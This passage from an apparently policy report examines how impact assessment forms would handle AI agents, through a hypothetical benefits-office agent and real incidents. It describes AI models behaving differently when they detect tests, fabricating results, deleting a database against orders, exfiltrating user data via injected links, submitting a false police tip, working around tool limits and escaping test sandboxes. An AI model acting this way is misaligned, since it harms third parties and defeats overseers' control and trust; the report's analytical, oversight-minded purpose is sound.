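- Most sessions are in English, while a housing office in Lyon or Gdańsk works in another language.
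- Coverage of very long tasks is thin, while the benefits agent's shared notebook can carry a mistake through months of cases.
- Few scenarios involve impossible tasks, while an application can't be ready in ten days if the applicant is in hospital and doesn't answer letters.

Developers can fill such gaps quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published three weeks later, announced wider testing with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far, but Anthropic acknowledged that the testing still had limits.

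According to the same announcement, external evaluators, including METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) looked at how much the model might speed up AI research, and states that its summary does not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour fits what people intend. From the announcement, a buyer could easily conclude that outsiders had checked the model for misbehaviour. METR had access over ten business days for its capability tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. An assessor who writes "independently tested" on a form should add what the testers were looking for.

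The best argument against worrying about these risks comes from ordinary use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions to complete a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of responses, and it found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed and often critical commentary, tentatively agrees for the model that followed. An official could reasonably conclude that agents misbehave too rarely for an assessment form to ask about it.

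The low rate matters because these were real tasks rather than staged ones. But the benefits agent makes about 12,000 tool calls a month, each after a response from the model, so a rate of just under 0.01% would mean about one workaround a month. The count also includes only what the monitor detected, and a technology company's staff set different tasks from a housing office with a deadline. "Low" here refers to catastrophic harm, and a dozen families losing their rent support in a year would be well below that level.

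### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or a simulated computer with odd flaws. Training on many graded exercises can teach a model to pick up on these clues, so recognising a test need not involve anything like suspicion. The model sometimes mentions the test in its reasoning text, but in other cases researchers find signs of recognition only in its internal activity.

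*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs connecting evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed, or even in which direction.

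A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted chance to cheat. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment, chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests, and calls the results very tentative. Still, if a vendor measured 7% in an obvious test and the rate in real use were 34%, the office would underestimate the problem almost fivefold.

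The published rate could also be too high. In some transcripts that Anthropic examined, internal signs suggested that the model thought the setting was fake, and it then took the forbidden action. It might have behaved better if real people had been at stake. An assessor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by doubling the published rate.

Evaluation awareness weakens every piece of evidence that an office can collect before launch, whichever form it is completing. The obvious way to get the evidence of effectiveness that the EDPB wants is to run a trial. However, the earlier estimate from 200 pilot cases holds only if live cases resemble the pilot. If the office made up its 200 applicants, the agent might treat them differently from real ones. Unlike a laboratory, the office has real applications, so it could get better evidence from a trial in which a clerk approves each letter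 and status change before it takes effect. Even then, the agent might behave differently once the clerk stops checking.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes, among the limitations of its safety case, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that a model's tendencies may change suddenly with scale. A benefits office that relies on the developer's tests takes on both uncertainties, and it would be sensible to record them next to the likelihood rating.

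### The agent's account of its own work

Records from live use are better evidence only if the agent didn't write them. If the benefits agent skips the income check in 20 of 1,000 cases but writes "income confirmed" in all 1,000 summaries, an officer could read every summary without finding the 20. Asking the agent whether it made the check doesn't help much, since the answer comes from the same source.

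Anthropic reports that an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote a computer game in a chat where it couldn't run code, then claimed that "in my runs" one strategy won decisively. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and its output indicated that the model was inventing the result. A benefits office can't examine a rented model this way, but it wouldn't need to in a case like this, because a log of tool use would show that no code had run.

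An agent's reasoning text is too incomplete to substitute for a log, although it seems to explain each step. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs, but its reasoning showed full awareness of the situation and gave a justification in only 30% of all runs. At least 45% of the runs with misbehaviour therefore lacked such reasoning. Anthropic also reports weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor than earlier models.

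The fields on logging and human oversight therefore need more specific answers. "The system keeps a record of its actions" could truthfully describe either a log that the surrounding software writes or an account that the agent writes itself. The assessor should state which it is and whether the agent can alter it. The assessor should also state whether the record includes what each tool returned as well as what the agent requested, because a request to the income register proves little if the register never replied.

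With such a log, the office could check the case notes against the record in every case, rather than in one case out of fifty. A short program could look for a mail server receipt for each "letter sent" and a register reply for each "income confirmed", and pass any mismatches to a clerk. It could also flag any file the agent closed before the thirty days were up. The officer who makes the decision should see the register's reply on screen next to the agent's summary.

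A log can show that the agent opened last year's file and never queried the register, but not why it recommended a refusal. The agent's stated reasons earn mitigation points in the Canadian AIA, but they don't reliably explain the recommendation either, so an officer should check them against the documents in the file before sending them to an applicant.

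## Capability measurements and the rules for reviewing an assessment

A likelihood rating based on tests of one model holds only while the office keeps using that model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before release, considered it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" (Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards) on tasks with checkable results. That is a larger gain than a buyer would have expected from the version number. The faster such gains come, the sooner an assessment goes out of date, and the office may not notice unless a rule requires it to review the assessment.

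### How long a task an agent can finish

METR gives models a large set of tasks, many of them in software engineering, and rates each task by how long people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The usual calculation fits a curve like this one:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would finish 75% of four-hour tasks, and one with a 40-hour horizon would finish 91%.

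Those horizons are close to the published estimates for early and late 2026. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best models would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold between yearly reviews.

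The trend in time horizons is more certain than the estimate for any single model. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the analysis in several ways in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

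Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains, so a doubled time horizon doesn't mean doubled ability.

For a benefits office, the kind of task probably matters more than these corrections. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checking a payslip against the income register resembles the tasks on which models have improved fastest, but deciding whether a lodger belongs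 to the household is less like them. The horizon may therefore overstate progress on the harder part of the agent's work.

### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The agent has to discover by trial what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan its moves. People can solve all the games, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

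| Model | Date of score | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The first row comes from the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. The July score comes from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard setup in two commentaries, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted setup to reach 100%.

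These percentages can't be converted into a rate of wrongly closed files, because housing claims involve exceptions and missing papers, whereas a puzzle game has fixed rules and a clear win. But the skill is still relevant. An agent that can work out an unfamiliar system by trying things might also work out that setting a file to "closed" removes it from the count of late applications. An assessor had better grounds in March than in November for assuming that the agent would never discover this.

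### More ability from the same model

A vendor can also make an agent more capable without replacing the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the benchmark. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of dropping it. In its own runs, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, as IT之家 reports, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

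More computation per task has a similar effect. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The test cost about $26,000 at the maximum setting, compared with $48,000 at medium, because the model needed fewer moves. A vendor could therefore switch its customers to the stronger setting just to save money.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the near-perfect result to the harness, the software around the model. That is a fair objection to a claim about the model, but a benefits office uses the model and harness together, and the vendor can change either. An update that lets the benefits agent keep its reasoning throughout a long case would look like routine maintenance.

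The office can itself make an agent more capable by giving it tools and permissions. If the office let the benefits agent start payments, the agent could do something that even a new model couldn't do without that access. Granting the access takes no technical skill, and a colleague can do it in the time it takes to fill in an IT request.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether models gain abilities suddenly. The term for these, "emergent abilities", is narrower than emergent risk, since an emergent ability may be harmless. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks that smaller models failed and larger ones passed, often with an abrupt rise in between. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the abruptness came mostly from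 the metric. In arithmetic, for example, all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit to an answer with one wrong digit. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

The earlier example of a twenty-step task shows this effect. An agent that gets 99% of single steps right finishes the task correctly about 82% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 12%, and at 80%, to about 1%.

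A developer who measures single steps would see steady progress from 80% to 99%. The office handles whole cases, so it would see an agent that was useless for a long time and then suddenly rather good. Even if the jump comes from the metric, the office uses that metric to decide whether a clerk still needs to do the work.

Scoring does not seem to explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their general prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother metrics. In the two measurements from 2026, METR's horizon rose along a fairly steady exponential, while ARC-AGI-3 scores went from almost nothing to over 60% in six months. The difference matters to an assessor because smooth progress can warn the developer of a jump, but the benefits office gets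 that warning only if someone passes it on.

### What reopens each assessment

Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires a controller to review, where necessary, whether the processing still follows the DPIA, and to do so at least when the risk changes. A vendor's model update therefore triggers a review if it changes the risk, but the office would often need to do some reviewing to find out whether it has. An office could also compare the processing with its DPIA, see the entry "language model, hosted by provider", and conclude that nothing has changed.

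The EDPB's form has a field for a plan to monitor, review and update the safeguards that the assessor added, but none for when to review the DPIA itself. The EDPB wants the controller to record its method for deciding this "somewhere although it is not included in this template". A form can therefore be complete without a review date. A careful assessor could still add one, such as in the version log or the field for an end date or expiry conditions. The EDPB intends the expiry field for temporary processing, but the office could write there that its approval lapses when the provider replaces the model.

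Canadian departments must review an AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada lets them choose the interval but suggests shorter ones for systems with high volumes, many clients, a fast-changing environment or a Level III or IV rating. It is debatable whether a new model counts as a change in functionality. If an agent still reads applications and writes letters but now completes the difficult cases, officials could argue either that its functions are the same or that it has a new one. The second reading seems better, because the trigger exists to keep the assessment accurate. But reopening the AIA might achieve little, because the score would probably stay the same.

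One provision in Canada's rules could help. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary software in their systems. A provider that runs its model on its own servers is unlikely to hand over copies, but a department could at least require the provider by contract to announce each new version before switching to it.

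According to the European Commission, the deployer must update the information in the FRIA if it considers that any of the required elements has changed or is no longer up to date. The model is not one of the six elements, but replacing it could make one of them, the specific risks of harm, out of date. New instructions for use from the provider would be a clearer reason to update, because the deployer must take the provider's information into account. But the duty depends on what the deployer "considers", so an office that never thinks about the model change has arguably not triggered it.

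The only list written specifically for agents is in the Government of Canada's guide on agentic AI, which tells departments to reassess the risks if an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or if the relevant law or policy does. The list covers most of the ways an office can make its own agent more capable, but not a change of model. Elsewhere, the guide warns that quality can drift as "data, tools or configurations change", and advises spot checks and occasional comparisons with human experts doing the same work. Those checks might reveal a new model's effects, but adding "or model" to the list would be simpler.

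### A year with the benefits agent

Suppose the office approves the benefits agent on 2 March 2026 and sets a yearly review. In spring, the agent passes about 200 of each month's 1,000 applications to a clerk because they are too difficult for it. The table shows how the rules would apply to later changes. Its last two columns assume a Canadian federal office instead of the European one. The table omits the FRIA because the duty to complete one starts only in December 2027.

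| Date | Change | DPIA | AIA | Canadian guide on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | The vendor replaces the model | Review if the risk has changed | Arguable | Model not listed |
| 10 August 2026 | The vendor lets the agent keep its reasoning between steps | Review if the risk has changed | Unlikely | Not clearly listed |
| 21 September 2026 | The office adds a tool that looks up local rents | Review if the risk has changed | Review | Reassess |
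| 16 November 2026 | The vendor replaces the model again | Review if the risk has changed | Arguable | Model not listed |
| 2 March 2027 | The yearly review falls due | Review | Review | Depends on the office's own schedule |

The rent lookup, which only reads public figures, is probably the least important of the four changes, but it is the only one that clearly triggers both Canadian rules. An assessor who reopened the file in September could add a row for the new tool and leave the model's row unchanged.

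After 15 June the agent completes almost all the difficult cases itself. Nobody at the office decided this; the agent was always told to pass on what it could not handle, and the new model can handle more. On the illustrative curve above, if a difficult case takes a clerk four hours, the old model would have got 75% of these cases right and a much better one would get 91%. In spring, the agent's failures did little damage because a clerk did the difficult cases. With the better model, about 18 of the 200 would go wrong each month without a clerk having worked on them. The applicants with the most complicated lives may therefore be worse off, even though the agent's success rate has improved. Between June and the yearly review, there would be about 1,700 difficult cases and 150 errors, although the officer who makes the final decision would presumably catch some of them.

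The office could have noticed the change in the first week of July by counting the cases that the agent passed to a clerk. If the assessor had written "about 200 cases a month go to a clerk" in March, a fall to ten would have shown that the assessment no longer described the agent. This check requires no knowledge of the model. Recording the figure would also settle the argument about "scope", since the office would have a record of what the scope was.

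### When a better model changes little

The yearly schedule is defensible because benchmarks measure what a model can do under test conditions, while the risk to applicants depends on what the office lets the agent do. If the model gets better at solving puzzles but the agent keeps the same five tools, it is still a clerical agent. Benchmark scores also overstate how well models do ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that lead its own capabilities index.

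This defence holds when permissions limit the harm and the assessment never relied on the model's weakness. For example, a tool might read one application at a time and show a clerk which documents are missing, but be unable to write to anyone, change a file or see another case. A model ten times as capable could do no more damage with that access, and would probably make fewer mistakes. The Canadian guide recommends such limits, including read-only access by default and a visible "draft only" label. An office that follows this advice faces less risk from a vendor's update.

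The benefits agent does not meet these conditions. Its assessment assumed that clerks would get the difficult cases, but that was true only because the old model could not handle them. Its permissions are also much wider than its work requires. An older model may never have connected a new application with a joint claim from years ago. A more capable one might find the old claim, infer that both partners should be told about the change of address, and write to the husband. The agent already had this permission in March, but was less likely to use it in this way.

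Better models can also weaken human review of their outputs. The Canadian guide warns that staff under pressure may begin to treat recommendations as decisions, and that this risk exists whether or not the outputs are trustworthy. An officer who finds a mistake in every fourth summary will keep reading the documents, but may stop if mistakes become rare, even though no permission has changed.

If vendors released models every ten weeks, reopening the whole assessment for every update would put the office through the process about five times a year. A Canadian peer review can take up to three months, so the reviewers might still be writing about one model when the next arrived. The office could instead use a short test to decide which updates need further review. It could keep 200 old applications with known outcomes, run them through each new model before it handles live cases, and compare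 the letters, status changes and handovers to clerks with the previous results. If the agent hands three cases to clerks instead of forty, the office has a reason to reopen the assessment that day.

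## Incidents with AI agents, checked against the forms

The benefits agent's early closures are invented, but since 2025 companies and individuals have described real cases in which an agent did something its operator did not want. These cases are a good test of the forms because somebody could have filled one in beforehand. With hindsight, though, any incident would fit in an empty box headed "risks", so a fairer test counts a question only if an ordinary assessor, answering it truthfully before the incident, would have named the permission or instruction that went wrong.

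Only the DPIA might have applied to the cases below. The Canadian AIA did not apply because no Canadian federal department was using an agent to make decisions about clients, and the FRIA did not apply because none of the uses was on the AI Act's high-risk list.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin described all this on X at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

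The harm was modest because Lemkin could restore the data, although the agent had wrongly reported that he couldn't. Depending on what information the agent had, that message may have been deceptive or just a bad guess. A user who believed it might have given up on the records.

SaaStr was probably the controller of the records. It may not have been required to do a DPIA, since the GDPR covers an American company only in some circumstances and a list of business contacts is hardly high-risk. But a careful DPIA would have caught the problem. The inventory of assets on the EDPB's form, which came out eight months later, would have included both the agent and the live database, and the explainer lists wrong access rights as a source of threats. A colleague who read "coding agent, can delete live records" would surely have asked why, even without a theory about an agent's goals.

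An assessor might also have listed Lemkin's order to stop as a safeguard. The order was only text in a conversation, and the agent could still run a command that violated it. Separate databases would have made the deletion impossible. An instruction to a language model would rarely meet the EDPB's standard for an "implemented" safeguard.

### A leak through a restricted tool

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, described a leak in July 2026 that a careful DPIA could also have caught. Researchers built a website that asked visiting AI assistants to identify their users. Anthropic's Claude could fetch web pages, but its tool limited which ones, so the website offered links for individual letters and Claude spelled out the answer by following them in order. The researchers obtained the user's name, home city and employer. This was a demonstration, and there is no sign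 that anyone used the method to steal data.

The Spanish authority would count each of these page visits as a partial output. On the EDPB's form, a hurried assessor would tick "collection" for a tool that fetches web pages, since the agent uses the tool to read. An assessor who also ticked "sharing" would have to write down what the agent might share, which is anything it has in memory. For a benefits office's agent with web access, that could include applicants' case files. The office would already have to carry out a DPIA for those files, so the law's scope is not the obstacle.

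Such weaknesses are not rare in agents that read text from strangers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites a security researcher who found more than 30 vulnerabilities across more than ten AI coding tools in late 2025, and an attack that used invisible characters to hide instructions in configuration files. A data protection officer filling in the form alone might not know about these findings, though a security engineer probably would.

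### An agent with no organisation behind it

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. By his own account, the agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The post threatened his reputation, and when he wrote about the incident he did not know who was running the agent.

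The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003, under the earlier directive, that putting other people's data on the open internet does not count as one. Someone in Europe who ran such an agent could therefore be a controller and might, on a strict reading, owe a DPIA. A hobbyist is very unlikely to write one, but if someone had, the description of the processing might have exposed the risk, because the agent could publish text about named people without anyone reading it first. The benefits agent has a similar power over letters, but an identifiable office owns it and has to answer for it.

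### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page about an unsolved homicide had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip mentioned a sighting of "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

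Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but if the tip had got past the spam filter, it could have wasted detectives' time or sent them to the home of someone on that street.

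The model had seen nobody near the scene, so the tip was a deceptive output even if the model treated the task as an exercise. It was also mild goal-directed misbehaviour, because the model completed its task by taking a step that Anthropic did not want. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A shorter rule that let the model read any page but submit nothing would have covered the police form.

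A DPIA would probably not have helped. Anthropic ran the test and would have written the DPIA, but the GDPR does not protect data about the dead, and the person in the tip did not exist, so an assessor would have struggled to find a data subject to enter in the threat tables. The police had an interest in the matter but couldn't assess an agent they didn't know would visit their website.

The best question for this case is the FRIA's question about which categories of people are likely to be affected, though Anthropic was not required to complete a FRIA. For an agent that acts on random web pages, the truthful answer is anyone who runs or relies on a website. An assessor who wrote that would probably have wanted to limit what the agent could submit.

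### Working around restrictions

Anthropic disclosed the tip together with other cases in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

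In most of the cases, according to Fortune, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence". A benefits agent would face the same situation whenever an applicant had not replied and the ten days were running out. The link shorteners resemble the leak that Willison described, except that nobody outside Anthropic had to suggest the workaround. In both cases, the limit on the tool would have looked like an adequate safeguard on a form.

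In another case, the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Many offices will want an agent to prepare documents but leave a person to send them. If an assessment says "a clerk sends every letter", the assessor needs to find out whether the software blocks the agent from sending letters or the agent has only been instructed not to.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The October report also covers Anthropic's internal use of Claude. A company that uses its own model for everyday work is both a developer and a deployer, so a deployer's form could in principle apply to some of that use.

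### Intrusions during security tests

The more serious incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. The same outside partner built all four evaluations.

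In the worst case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model accessed several hundred rows of that company's live data and continued despite apparent evidence that the system was real, according to Fortune (2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google has said a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a test. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in August. OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

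The developers would have assessed these tests, but a DPIA would probably have ended at the first step, because someone planning an attack on an invented company could honestly write that the test involved no personal data. The EDPB's list of threat sources includes misconfigurations, which is what went wrong at Anthropic, but an assessor reaches that list only after deciding that there are personal data to protect. It would have been better to ask what the model could reach if the isolation failed, a question that security engineers routinely ask but that none of the three forms includes.

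The companies that the models broke into, by contrast, should already have covered outside attacks in any DPIA they had written for their own data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's note on the Hugging Face case, concludes that victims' duties to report breaches are unchanged, but that it is less clear who is liable for an agent's acts.

The Hugging Face case also involved emergent risk. Küsters says in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the technical details point to a group of model instances sharing ways to break in, rather than a single rogue agent. If the benefits office ran ten copies of its agent with one shared notebook, a shortcut one copy found could spread to the other nine. The DPIA would list the notebook as an asset, but the form would not prompt the assessor to consider what the copies might pass to one another.

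### Whether the AI Act covers testing

A deployer's form does not cover a developer's own testing, so the law would have to address these incidents through providers' duties. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on systems and models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how Article 2(8) applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

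Küsters thinks the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face attack outside the Act's reporting rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, disagrees. He told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission has said that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it will judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies legal certainty. He said lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover such escapes.

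Both sides can find support in the Act. The Commission told Soares that the duties on providers of advanced models apply from the start of a large pre-training run until the model is retired. Those early duties would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, which may be well after a company suffers an intrusion.

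The answer may differ between incidents. MLex describes the OpenAI models as unreleased, so the exemption fits them best. It is much harder to invoke for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale for about nine months when it sent the false tip, and which Anthropic had deliberately let act on live websites. Even so, the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose. Few customers would want a model to invent tasks on random web pages, so this may not count as real-world testing. The heaviest duties also apply only to models with systemic risk, and a small model may not qualify.

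The Commission has started to act without settling the question. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after considering the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions cover how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's newsletter. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Soares also reports that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another escape during testing, in May. Some officials therefore seem to think that the duty to report can apply to tests.

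Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep models off the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines, but Soares writes that it can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told her that a provider could respond by shutting down one model and using another. He would like regulators to specify what they can demand after an incident, possibly including limits on internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. Such limits would have protected the Philadelphia police better than any of the three forms.

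If the Commission's broad reading prevails, developers will have to evaluate and report more, but the questions for the benefits office will stay the same.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

A single false tip shows that an agent can affect people no assessor had in mind. It does not help an office choose between a likelihood of 2 and 3 on the data protection form, because the office would need to know how many times agents did similar work without incident.

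The rate of intrusions Anthropic found depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three intrusions. In August, after gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four and no others of similar severity. The rate was one in 47,000 in the first search and about one in 120 million in the wider one. Neither rate would apply to housing claims, since most of the 481 million transcripts had little to do with hacking and the benefits agent's work has nothing to do with it.

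The count also depends on how severe an event must be to be included. Anthropic published the result of the wider search in September and disclosed the false tip a month later. The two disclosures are consistent because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the intrusions. But a benefits office would care about something as minor as a false form, which a search for serious break-ins might miss.

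Monitoring of ordinary use at least counts uneventful responses as well as incidents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002% of responses. At that rate, the benefits agent, with 12,000 tool calls a month, would produce fewer than one such response in three years. The rate has the same limits as Anthropic's monitoring results for Fable 5.1. Küsters doubts that monitoring models' reasoning text offers much practical protection, because being able to detect a problem in one transcript is different from raising an alarm across millions.

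The count also depends on how much each developer searches for incidents and publishes them. In the staged tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved far less than the Google and OpenAI models in the same table. But a count of public cases might suggest that Claude is the worst-behaved model, because Anthropic has published several detailed reports about its own models.

Public lists also mix misbehaviour with misuse. Liu and colleagues include a case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage against about 30 targets. The agent carried out 80–90% of the attack, but it was pursuing the goal its operators gave it, so the case does not help estimate how often agents depart from their operators' wishes.

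The people in the deployer cases were unusually well placed to notice and report the incidents. Lemkin has a large audience in the software business, and Shambaugh could see that an agent had submitted the code. If an agent closes a housing applicant's file on the ninth day, the applicant gets a letter in the office's name and has no reason to suspect that an agent was involved. Published reports of incidents at benefits offices could therefore remain rare even if early closures were common.

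For each incident, the assessor can ask whether the office's own agent has the same permission. This is more useful than treating the incidents as statistics. The benefits agent can change live records, like Replit's agent, and send false statements to outsiders without approval, like Claude Haiku 4.5. It can't fetch web pages, so the leak that Willison described would need another route, such as the mail tool. An assessor could work through these cases in an afternoon and remove permissions without estimating how likely each incident is.

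## Completed assessments and surveys of the people who write them

Several governments have published completed assessments of systems that use language models, so readers can check whether the assessors thought of any of the three risks. Researchers have also interviewed people who assess high-risk AI and people who build agents.

### A pay assistant, assessed twice

Canada's federal government has a backlog of pay problems linked to its payroll system, Phoenix. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant for the staff who resolve these cases. The assistant compares an employee's account data with collective agreements and pay rules, then writes a summary with recommendations. Its first cases were more than a year old and concerned "acting" pay, which employees receive for temporarily filling a more senior job.

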